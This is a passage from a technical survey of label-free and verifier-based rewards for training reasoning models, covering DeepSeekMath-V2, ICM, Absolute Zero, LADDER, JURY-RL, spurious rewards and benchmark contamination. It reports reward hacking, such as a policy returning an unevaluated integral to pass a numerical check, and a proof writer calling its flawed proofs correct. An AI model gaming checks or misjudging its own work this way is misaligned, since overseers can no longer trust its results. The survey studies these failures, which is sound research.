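The checker's overall accuracy is best read against the score it would get by giving every solution the same verdict. After training, 86.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own MATH-500 solutions were right, up from 54.0%. It solved 76.8% of those problems, so approving every solution would have scored about 77%. On AIME 2024, 58.8% of its verdicts were right, but it solved only 14.6% of the problems, so rejecting every solution would have scored about 85%.

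Checkers can also collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier method that did not balance positive and negative examples, the checker learned to reject every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. In another test, they removed the checker's reasoning before its verdict. Its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a stock sentence within 100 updates, and its verdicts became less accurate.

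### Rewarding a checker for real flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 starts from mathematicians' grades of proofs and of the verifier's analyses, instead of votes. Shao and colleagues used the grades of the analyses to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

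where the three factors measure whether the analysis follows the required format, how close its score is to the human score, and how well the meta-verifier rates it. An analysis with the right score but invented flaws therefore earns little. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof writer to judge its own proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of its reward. The proof's score counts for 76% and the self-assessment for 24%. If the format is right and the analysis describes any flaws accurately, the rewards are:

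| Proof | Writer's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

For the hardest problems, the system wrote and refined many proofs until one passed 64 separate checks. If a single check finds a certain flaw 5% of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. More checks don't help if the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all, just as more samples don't correct a majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

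Human experts graded the competition solutions, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that the automatic labels from the last two training rounds agreed well with experts' judgements.

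### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use no human grades and don't rely on separate verdicts. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that make sense together. It shows a pretrained model many labelled examples and measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

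$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised process reward model scores error positions jointly in a similar way.

Suppose two questions have two different answers each. If the model can predict each correct label with probability 0.9, the log-probabilities sum to −0.42. Labeling all four answers "true" may make the labels easier to predict, say with probability 0.95 each, for a sum of −0.21. But two different answers to the same question can't both be true. With $\alpha = 1$, these two contradictions, each counted in both orders, lower the total to −4.21, so the correct labels score higher.

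A large dataset has too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It sometimes also accepts a change that lowers it, which helps the search recover from poor early labels, but it does this less often as it goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the result.

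In tests on Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels at judging GSM8K solutions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it matched correct labels with the 70B model but fell somewhat short with the 8B model. It beat training on crowdsourced human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. ICM was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators.

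Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model used in producing Claude 4 Opus gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, so a search for coherent labels seems a weaker substitute for the answer checks usually used to train reasoning models.

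ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the correct choice was always the poem that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Logical consistency can't always make up for this. If someone reversed every preference between two responses, the labels would still be consistent. Only the pretrained model's understanding of "helpful" favours one set of labels over the other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well, and it calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because this approximation comes from the model's earlier training.

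## Checks from outside the model that need no answer key

Unlike a judge, a Python interpreter or a proof checker can't share a model's misconceptions. But it tests exactly what someone has specified, which may not match the question.

### Running a program

Predicting what a program will do takes reasoning, but running it takes almost none. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use this to train a model on tasks that it writes itself. Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, the model might propose a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the input [3, 4, 8]. Python runs it and returns 12, which becomes the correct answer. The same model then attempts one of three types of task:

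- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output, 12.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [12] is as good as [3, 4, 8].
- **Induction:** given a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, write the program. Python tests it on the pairs that the solver has not seen.

A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The model also earns a reward for proposing the task. This reward is $1-\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the share of several attempts that succeed, or 0 if all succeed or all fail. It is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. For example, a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. Absolute Zero can count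 correct answers, whereas R-Zero could only measure how far the solver's answers agreed.

These are average accuracies before and after training, on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
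| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7B coding model's two scores average 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics questions with answers. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same start. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 without any of this training, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow instructions and finish an answer.

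People chose the three task types, wrote the prompts and listed the software packages that programs may not use, but they did not write the questions or answers. Python and the code from which the base model learned to program also came from people.

An answer can pass execution even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. A solver that misreads the program above as adding *all* the numbers could also propose [12], and it would pass. In induction, a program that adds only multiples of four passes if the hidden inputs, which the model wrote itself, happen to contain no other even numbers. Python also runs each proposed program twice to reject random ones, but a program that returns one value 90% of the time and another value otherwise would still pass 82% of the time.

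### Testing a property of the answer

Some answers have a property that a program can test without knowing the answer. To integrate a function $f$ is to find a function $F$ whose rate of change is $f$. Finding $F$ can be hard, but any proposed $F$ must satisfy

$$F(b) - F(a) = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx,$$

and a computer can estimate the right-hand side numerically. If $f(x) = 2x$ and the policy proposes $x^2$, both sides equal 0.61 between 3 and 3.1. If it proposes $2x^2$, the left side is 1.22 and the answer fails.

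In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) apply this test at five random points between −10 and 10, on intervals of length 0.1, and accept a difference of up to 1%. A model generates easier variants of hard integrals, for instance by lowering an exponent, and the policy trains on these variants. Training on about 5,000 variants of ten problems raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on 100 other problems from 1% to 82%. The initial score was so low because they had deliberately chosen problems that this model could not solve. Training on the ten original problems alone never raised the score above 3%, and it fell to 0% within 30 updates, because even a perfect check provides no training signal when every attempt fails.

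A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 50% to 73% on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam after training on variants of earlier exams. Simonds and Yoshiyama then gave it 100 more updates on variants of each question it had missed, and report a score of 90%. They counted a question as solved if the model produced a correct solution at any point during those updates, so the 90% isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

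The policy soon began to exploit gaps in the check. It sometimes returned the original integral unevaluated, which passes the numerical comparison without solving the problem, so Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters against such replies. The tolerance also lets some wrong answers through. The integral of $200 + \cos x$ is $200x + \sin x$, but $200x$ alone is within 1% on every interval, so a policy that omitted the second term would earn full reward. People still have to supply a few starting problems and a test designed for one kind of question. Another kind of question would need a different test, which may not exist.

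### Proving the majority's answer

Formal proof can check more of mathematics than numerical tests can. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer among the policy's rollouts and checks whether Lean can confirm it. If it can, rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

One of their examples asks for the largest value of $xy(72-3x-4y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. Suppose that the vote favours 1152. Three models, each with 32 billion parameters, then take over:

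1. The first translates the question and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, here that the least upper bound of all such values equals 1152. It makes up to eight attempts.
2. The second compares the translations with the original and selects one that seems faithful.
3. The third tries up to 16 times to write a proof, which Lean checks.

In this case the proof succeeded. A language model that judged the same answer assumed that $x = y$ and reached the wrong verdict.

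Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the question. For example, if the translation omits the condition that $x$ and $y$ are positive, the expression can grow without limit at large negative values. Lean's mathematics library assigns an unbounded set of real numbers a least upper bound of 0 by convention, so Lean could then accept a valid proof that the answer is 0. Mistranslation is the main reason only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. A 72-billion-parameter judge did worse, as only 75.9% of the answers it approved were right, although it approved more of the correct answers (96.1% against 88.0%).

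Lean also never receives the policy's reasoning. A separate model writes the proof, so a guessed answer of 1152 gets the same reward as a derived one. People still supply the questions, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, and the training data for the three helper models.

### When Lean finds no proof

A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation may have failed or the proof may have been too hard to find. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, this happened on 47% of questions at the start and 29% after 400 updates. Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be safe, but the question would then provide no training signal for GRPO.

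JURY-RL instead turns to the rollouts that disagreed with the majority. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the group. For a dissenting rollout $i$, let $z_i$ be the fraction of the *other* dissenters that gave the same answer as $i$, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these fractions. The fallback reward, called ResZero, is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha(1-\alpha) & \text{majority answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{any other answer,}\end{cases}$$

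with $c = 0.01$ in the experiments. The rewards in a group add up to zero. For a group in which four rollouts end in 15, three in 12 and one in 9, they are:

| Final answer | Rollouts | ResZero reward | Advantage | Advantage with plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 | +1 |
| 12 | 3 | +0.086 | +0.84 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 | −1 |

ResZero barely penalises the majority answer here. It mostly moves probability from the rarest answer to the second most common one, which helps if the correct answer is 12.

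The result changes if the dissenters all agree with one another, or if no two of them agree. Then $z_i = \bar z$ for every dissenter, and only the tiny terms with $c$ remain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these terms up to full size. If five rollouts end in 15 and three end in different wrong answers, each majority rollout gets −0.77 and each error gets +1.29, the exact opposite of what a majority vote would give. The size of $c$ then makes practically no difference, although Chen and colleagues say it controls the strength of the penalty.

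This can do harm when the majority answer was right but Lean failed to prove it. The published rates imply that about one in eight unproved majority answers was correct at the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run. The runner-up that gets rewarded is also usually wrong, since even when the majority was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups contained no correct rollout. ResZero probably helps mainly by keeping answers varied, and the number of different answers per question stayed high during training.

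Chen and colleagues trained on 7,500 MATH problems for six passes. These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general tasks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Plain voting | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Lean, with 0 when no proof is found | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
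| Known answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL beat plain voting on all three models and roughly matched training with known answers. On five sets of mathematics problems, it scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than that training when a question counted as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct.

Another of their comparisons is a reason for caution about gaps of two or three points. The majority answer earned 1 if Lean proved it and, through the fallback, also earned 1 if Lean did not, so the reward as described is identical to plain voting. Yet this version scored 28.3% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, which is 4.4 and 7.3 points below the runs labelled plain voting. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse, but if the rewards are identical, the difference must come from chance or from something unreported. That difference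 is larger than JURY-RL's lead.

The proof check is also slow at first. It adds about 200 seconds to an update that otherwise takes 100, though the added time falls as the program reuses earlier verdicts.

### Predicting existing text

Programs, integrals and proofs cover a narrow range of subjects, but people have written about almost everything. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns any document into questions by hiding what comes next. Given "Electric force grows with charge", the policy reasons about how the sentence might continue, then predicts the next word. If that word in the document is "size", a rollout that predicts "size" earns 1 and any other prediction earns 0. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next segment of text as the target instead of the next token.

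Much text can be predicted without reasoning. After "the square root", almost any trace, even a nonsensical one, can end in "of" and earn the reward. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to find the tokens that are hard to predict and trained mostly on those. Valid continuations can still go unrewarded, because the reward measures agreement with one author's wording. In the sentence about charge, "magnitude" would fit equally well but earns nothing. The policy also earns the reward for repeating the author's mistakes.

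Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% when the original model predicted them directly. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Nobody had to label the training text for this purpose, but it consisted of 4,428 competition problems with solutions that mathematicians had already written. Ordinary next-token training on the same text badly damaged the model. Dong and colleagues did not compare their method with RLVR on the answers to those problems.

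RLP gives partial credit. As Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define it, the reward for a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$ is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the true next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. This is a likelihood reward in which the next token serves as the reference answer.

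The comparison with no thought has less effect than it seems to, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compare several thoughts at each position. The no-thought term is the same for all of them, so it cancels out, as RLPR's baseline does apart from clipping. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.5 without a thought, 0.4 after one thought and 0.2 after another. Both thoughts make the prediction worse, but training still reinforces the first because it lowers the probability less.

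Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average over mathematics and science benchmarks nonetheless rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further supervised training and RLVR, the two models scored 42.5% and 39.9%, respectively. The lead over ordinary training thus roughly halved, to 2.6 points, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the gains "compound".

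### Recovering a hidden part of the question

The question can also supply the text to predict. DuPO, which He and colleagues group with methods that learn from unlabelled text, rewards an answer if the model can use it to reconstruct part of the input. For example, the question might be "Three boxes hold 4 pens each. How many pens are there?" and the answer 12. DuPO hides the 4 and has the model work out how many pens each box holds if three equal boxes hold 12 in total. The model recovers 4, so the answer earns a reward. An answer of 15 would give 5 pens per box, which doesn't match the hidden 4.

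Only the hidden number comes from outside the model. The model does the reconstruction itself, so it can repeat its mistake in reverse. If it adds 3 and 4 when it should multiply them, it may later subtract 3 from 7 and recover the 4. The answer must also contain enough information for the reconstruction. "No" is the right answer to whether 91 is prime, but nobody can recover 91 from it. For each type of question, someone must therefore decide which part to hide and make sure that the answer and the rest of the question determine it.

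### Whether these rewards keep working

He et al. argue that external rewards can scale where intrinsic rewards can't. In their view, what the model already knows limits intrinsic rewards. A compiler, by contrast, stays reliable as the policy improves, and a larger corpus provides more training signal.

The argument is sound for the checker itself, since Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as reliably as a school exercise, but it is weaker for everything around the checker. A stronger policy is also better at finding a missing test or a loose tolerance, as the returned integral signs show. JURY-RL's translator and consistency checker are language models, and both can make mistakes more often on harder material. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Chen and colleagues point out that an invalid translation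 only leaves the answer unproved. However, a valid but unfaithful translation can earn the reward, and their consistency checker was less precise on two outside test sets (80% and 82%) than on MATH-500 (88%).

A reliable check is also not enough for continued learning, because the policy must sometimes pass it. LADDER's accuracy levelled off at about 82% after 250 updates. After about 200 updates, Absolute Zero's 3B model seemed to stop improving at the kinds of task it practised, while the 7B and 14B models continued to improve.

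There is little evidence from long training runs so far. He et al. tested the claim only on Countdown, with the policy as its own judge. JURY-RL improved steadily for six passes, or about 350 updates, but plain voting didn't clearly collapse in that time either. With the most stable settings, voting has lasted about 1,000 updates. Of the methods here, only reinforcement pre-training has results beyond that, with next-token accuracy still rising at 1,200 updates. Its six measurements fit a smooth curve, but that is little evidence about reasoning on other tasks or much longer training. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same questions for several thousand updates, rewarding one by votes and the other by a program's verdicts.

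### Subjects without a check

Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents among the problems with no deterministic check. Several outcomes may be acceptable, and which is best can depend on context, people's preferences or consequences that appear much later. A program can confirm that a legal brief cites real cases, but not that its argument is persuasive. Even in programming, Absolute Zero leaves out programs with random behaviour because their outputs are harder to verify.

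Some methods extend automatic checking to more subjects by changing the format of the questions. He and colleagues describe Nemotron-CrossThink, which collects questions on law, physics and social science from the web and turns them into multiple choice. A program can then mark the responses, but it still relies on answers that came with the source. Text prediction needs no answer key and works in any subject with enough writing. In history or law, though, it rewards the policy for predicting what an author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

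## Which gains come from the reward, and for which models

Most of the gains described so far come from Qwen models and a few public mathematics benchmarks. A model can score higher on these after label-free training without reasoning any better. It may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program reads it, to use a familiar method more often, or to recall a published solution. To find out how much a reward contributed, researchers need to compare it with a meaningless reward in the same setup.

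### Tossing a coin for the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made this comparison. (This is a different Shao from the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training and gained the following after 300 updates:

| Reward | Responses that earn a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
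| Known answers | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat the coin toss by only 5.7 points. The vote may have contributed more than that, since both runs could have been approaching the same ceiling, but most of the gain clearly didn't require it. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the reward based on known answers did clearly better than the others. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, on a test where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

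Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped model families other than Qwen. OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only with rewards based on known answers. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It worked as well as rewards based on known answers for the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the Llama or OLMo models. TTRL's developers had reported a 15-point gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the training setup matters as well as the model family.

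### Habits the model already had

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code and wrote out the output it expected. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same within each group, that shift alone would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, or nearly half of the gain.

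The model could make this switch without training. When Shao and colleagues forced its responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also lowered that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model is more accurate when it reasons in words. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain in training came from questions on which it stopped writing code.

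Code explains only part of the gains. Rewarding only responses without Python removed the benefit of the format reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels help because many are close to the right answer, and because a response can match a label only if it ends in a readable answer.

The way researchers prompt the untrained model can also create an apparent gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the official chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's question from the model's reply. The base model, which had not learned to work with this template, scored about 51% on MATH-500 with it and 72% without it. Random rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, so removing the template helps at least as much as 300 updates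 with random rewards. Known answers had brought it to 78.5%, which is better than either starting score, but the gain over the score without the template is only about 6.5 points, rather than 29.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven reinforcement learning papers, three of which used confidence rewards, and found that most understated the untrained model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured accuracy. They compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, so better prompts might have raised the scores after training too. The size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but these results don't show that the gains were zero.

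### How random rewards can favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clipping in GRPO. Without clipping, random rewards should have no effect on average, because they push each response's probability up as often as down. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the policy wrote the response. Inside that range, upward and downward pushes still cancel out. Outside it, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away and leaves those that would move it back.

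For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the two effects balance. At 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never removes an upward push on this token, and the average push is upward. Clipping therefore makes the policy's most likely tokens even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 updates, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance. The first version of their paper did not settle what caused the gains from random rewards. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute those gains to clipping and warn that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

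Other researchers disagree about how much clipping explains. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that clipping makes the policy more confident, but that greater confidence alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the role of the prompt, including in an experiment that trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, lists clipping, memorised benchmarks and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and treats the question as open.

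### Questions the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions were in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they could write the rest word for word:

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% |
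| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 questions. Qwen2.5-7B completed and correctly answered a question about $2^{24}$ and perfect powers when given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and incorrect rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

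To test this on new questions, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Exact matches were rare because the answers had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for close answers. With correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

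The long-arithmetic experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen on every task. It doesn't isolate contamination as the cause of the gains on MATH-500, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways. For instance, long arithmetic offers less choice between methods, so Qwen may have had no better method for training to reinforce. New competition problems similar to those in MATH-500 would be a fairer test.

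Contamination also matters for majority voting and confidence rewards, which Wu and colleagues did not try on their new questions. When a model remembers an answer, it usually gives that answer often, with high confidence, and correctly. Agreement and confidence will therefore look like reliable signs of correctness on an old benchmark, even if they are much less reliable on questions the model has never seen.

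### Models too weak to vote

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same setup. These are accuracies on MATH-500:

| Size | Before training | Known answers | Intuitor | TTRL | CuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4% | 33.8% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B | 3.8% | 57.4% | 47.0% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
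| 7B | 58.2% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

TTRL made the smallest model's performance collapse. Often none of the model's rollouts for a question had the correct answer, so any majority answer was wrong. Training on easier questions helped. The model did best when trained on the two easiest of the data's five difficulty levels, and it nearly collapsed when training included level 4.

The 1.5B model's 50-point gains probably come mostly from changes in output format. It started at 3.8% on MATH-500 but already solved 55.3% of the word problems in GSM8K, a score that TTRL raised only to 58.5%.

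Roy and colleagues propose a remedy, CuMa, which trains on easy questions first and adds synthetic questions written by another language model. It also skips a question if no two rollouts give the same answer. Without that rule, if eight rollouts gave eight different answers, a tie-break would pick one as the "majority" and GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65. CuMa works without known correct answers, but a person or program has to sort the questions by difficulty.

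On MATH-500, CuMa greatly improved on TTRL for the 0.5B model but added less than a point at the other sizes. On GPQA, however, the 0.5B model's score fell from 28.8% to 22.7% with CuMa, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Qwen and Llama with the same reward

He et al. trained Llama and Qwen models on DAPO with majority voting. They tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of rollouts whose reward matches the one an answer key would give. For Llama 3.1 8B, reward accuracy collapsed by update 40. A supervised fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed at about update 200, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 80% throughout.

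The researchers attribute the difference to the Qwen family's greater stability. Earlier training also matters, since the most durable model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In a wider comparison of 11 models, every Llama variant eventually collapsed.

Smaller models often lasted longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and OctoThinker-3B outlasted OctoThinker-8B by about 40 updates. This doesn't contradict the results from Roy and colleagues, because those concern models so weak that they rarely find a correct answer, and because a model that lasts longer doesn't necessarily gain more.

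### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues use these differences to choose which model to train. For seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, they measured the *Model Collapse Step*, the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. They compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through the DAPO dataset with known answers. Models that collapsed later gained more. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, which is also commonly used to choose models.

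To save time, the test used settings that hasten collapse, with one question per gradient step. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. The test used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. The saving is smallest for the most promising models, because they take longest to collapse. At 32 questions per update, the figure used in the estimate, the last model went through 6,240 questions, more than a third of a full pass. The results also form two clusters, so they are better evidence that the test can separate poor candidates from good ones than that it can rank the good ones.

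He and colleagues state that the test needs no known answers. This is true of the training but not of the measurement. For a rollout $y_{i,j}$ on question $i$, they define

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[r_{\text{vote}}(y_{i,j}) = r_{\text{known}}(y_{i,j})\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of questions and $N$ the number of rollouts for each. The second reward comes from the answer key, so without known answers nobody can tell when the figure drops below 1%.

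Agreement among rollouts can't replace it, because a policy's rollouts can agree almost completely without the policy having collapsed, as in the run on 32 questions. A program could catch a policy that answers 1 to everything by counting how often the same final answer appears for unrelated questions, but it would miss a policy that settles on a different wrong answer for each question.

The 1% threshold can also miss a collapse. The policy that answered 1 to everything was right on about 2.4% of questions, so its reward accuracy would have levelled off above the threshold and the test would never have recorded a collapse. A higher threshold, checked on a few hundred labelled questions, would avoid this. The test is mainly used to choose a model for training on known answers, so labels should already be available.

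### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a policy answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another it is right 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer in the other 80%. Voting then makes it unanimous on both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single attempts | 40% | 50% |
| pass@16 | 98.6% | 50% |
| Average share of the leading answer | 70% | 100% |
| Questions on which the leading answer is right | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

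Accuracy rises, but the policy no longer produces the second answer however many times it is sampled, and agreement among its responses doesn't indicate which answers to trust. Both effects occur in practice. In the EVOL-RL experiments, TTRL lowered pass@16 on most tests. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority voting made the policy's token choices more certain, and did so faster than training with known answers. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, confidence scores separated right from wrong responses less well after training on confidence.

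Voting can also make a model less likely to state that it can't solve a problem. Suppose the correct answer is 12, five of eight rollouts state that the model can't solve the problem, and three give the answer 15. If the program counts only readable answers, 15 wins, and GRPO gives those three rollouts an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. With an answer key, all eight would get a reward of 0 and the policy wouldn't change. The invented band history in Gorbett and Shirazi's experiment is another example of this problem, though with a different label-free reward.

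Training could also change how a model handles harmful requests, which benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming can't detect. The closest measurement described so far is Zhu and colleagues' experiment with self-judged safety. It shows how errors in a safety reward can spread, but it doesn't show how a mathematics reward affects safety.

### A minimum test for a new reward

These problems suggest six requirements for an experiment that claims a label-free reward improved reasoning:

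1. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings, repeated with several seeds because the results vary by chance.
2. A run that rewards only a readable answer, along with the untrained model's score under its best ordinary prompt.
3. Models from at least two families, preferably including one that random rewards don't improve.
4. Several hundred questions written after the models' training data ended. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points with 30 questions and 2 points with 500.
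5. Training that continues until accuracy falls, or well beyond the 1,000 or so updates that majority voting has survived with the most stable settings.
6. A small labelled set that the policy never trains on, for choosing when to stop. It must be separate from the final test, or the choice will inflate the result.

The studies in this section meet the first five to different degrees:

| Study | Random reward | Format only | Several families | New questions | Run to collapse |
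|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | AIME 2025 only | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No vote or confidence reward tested |
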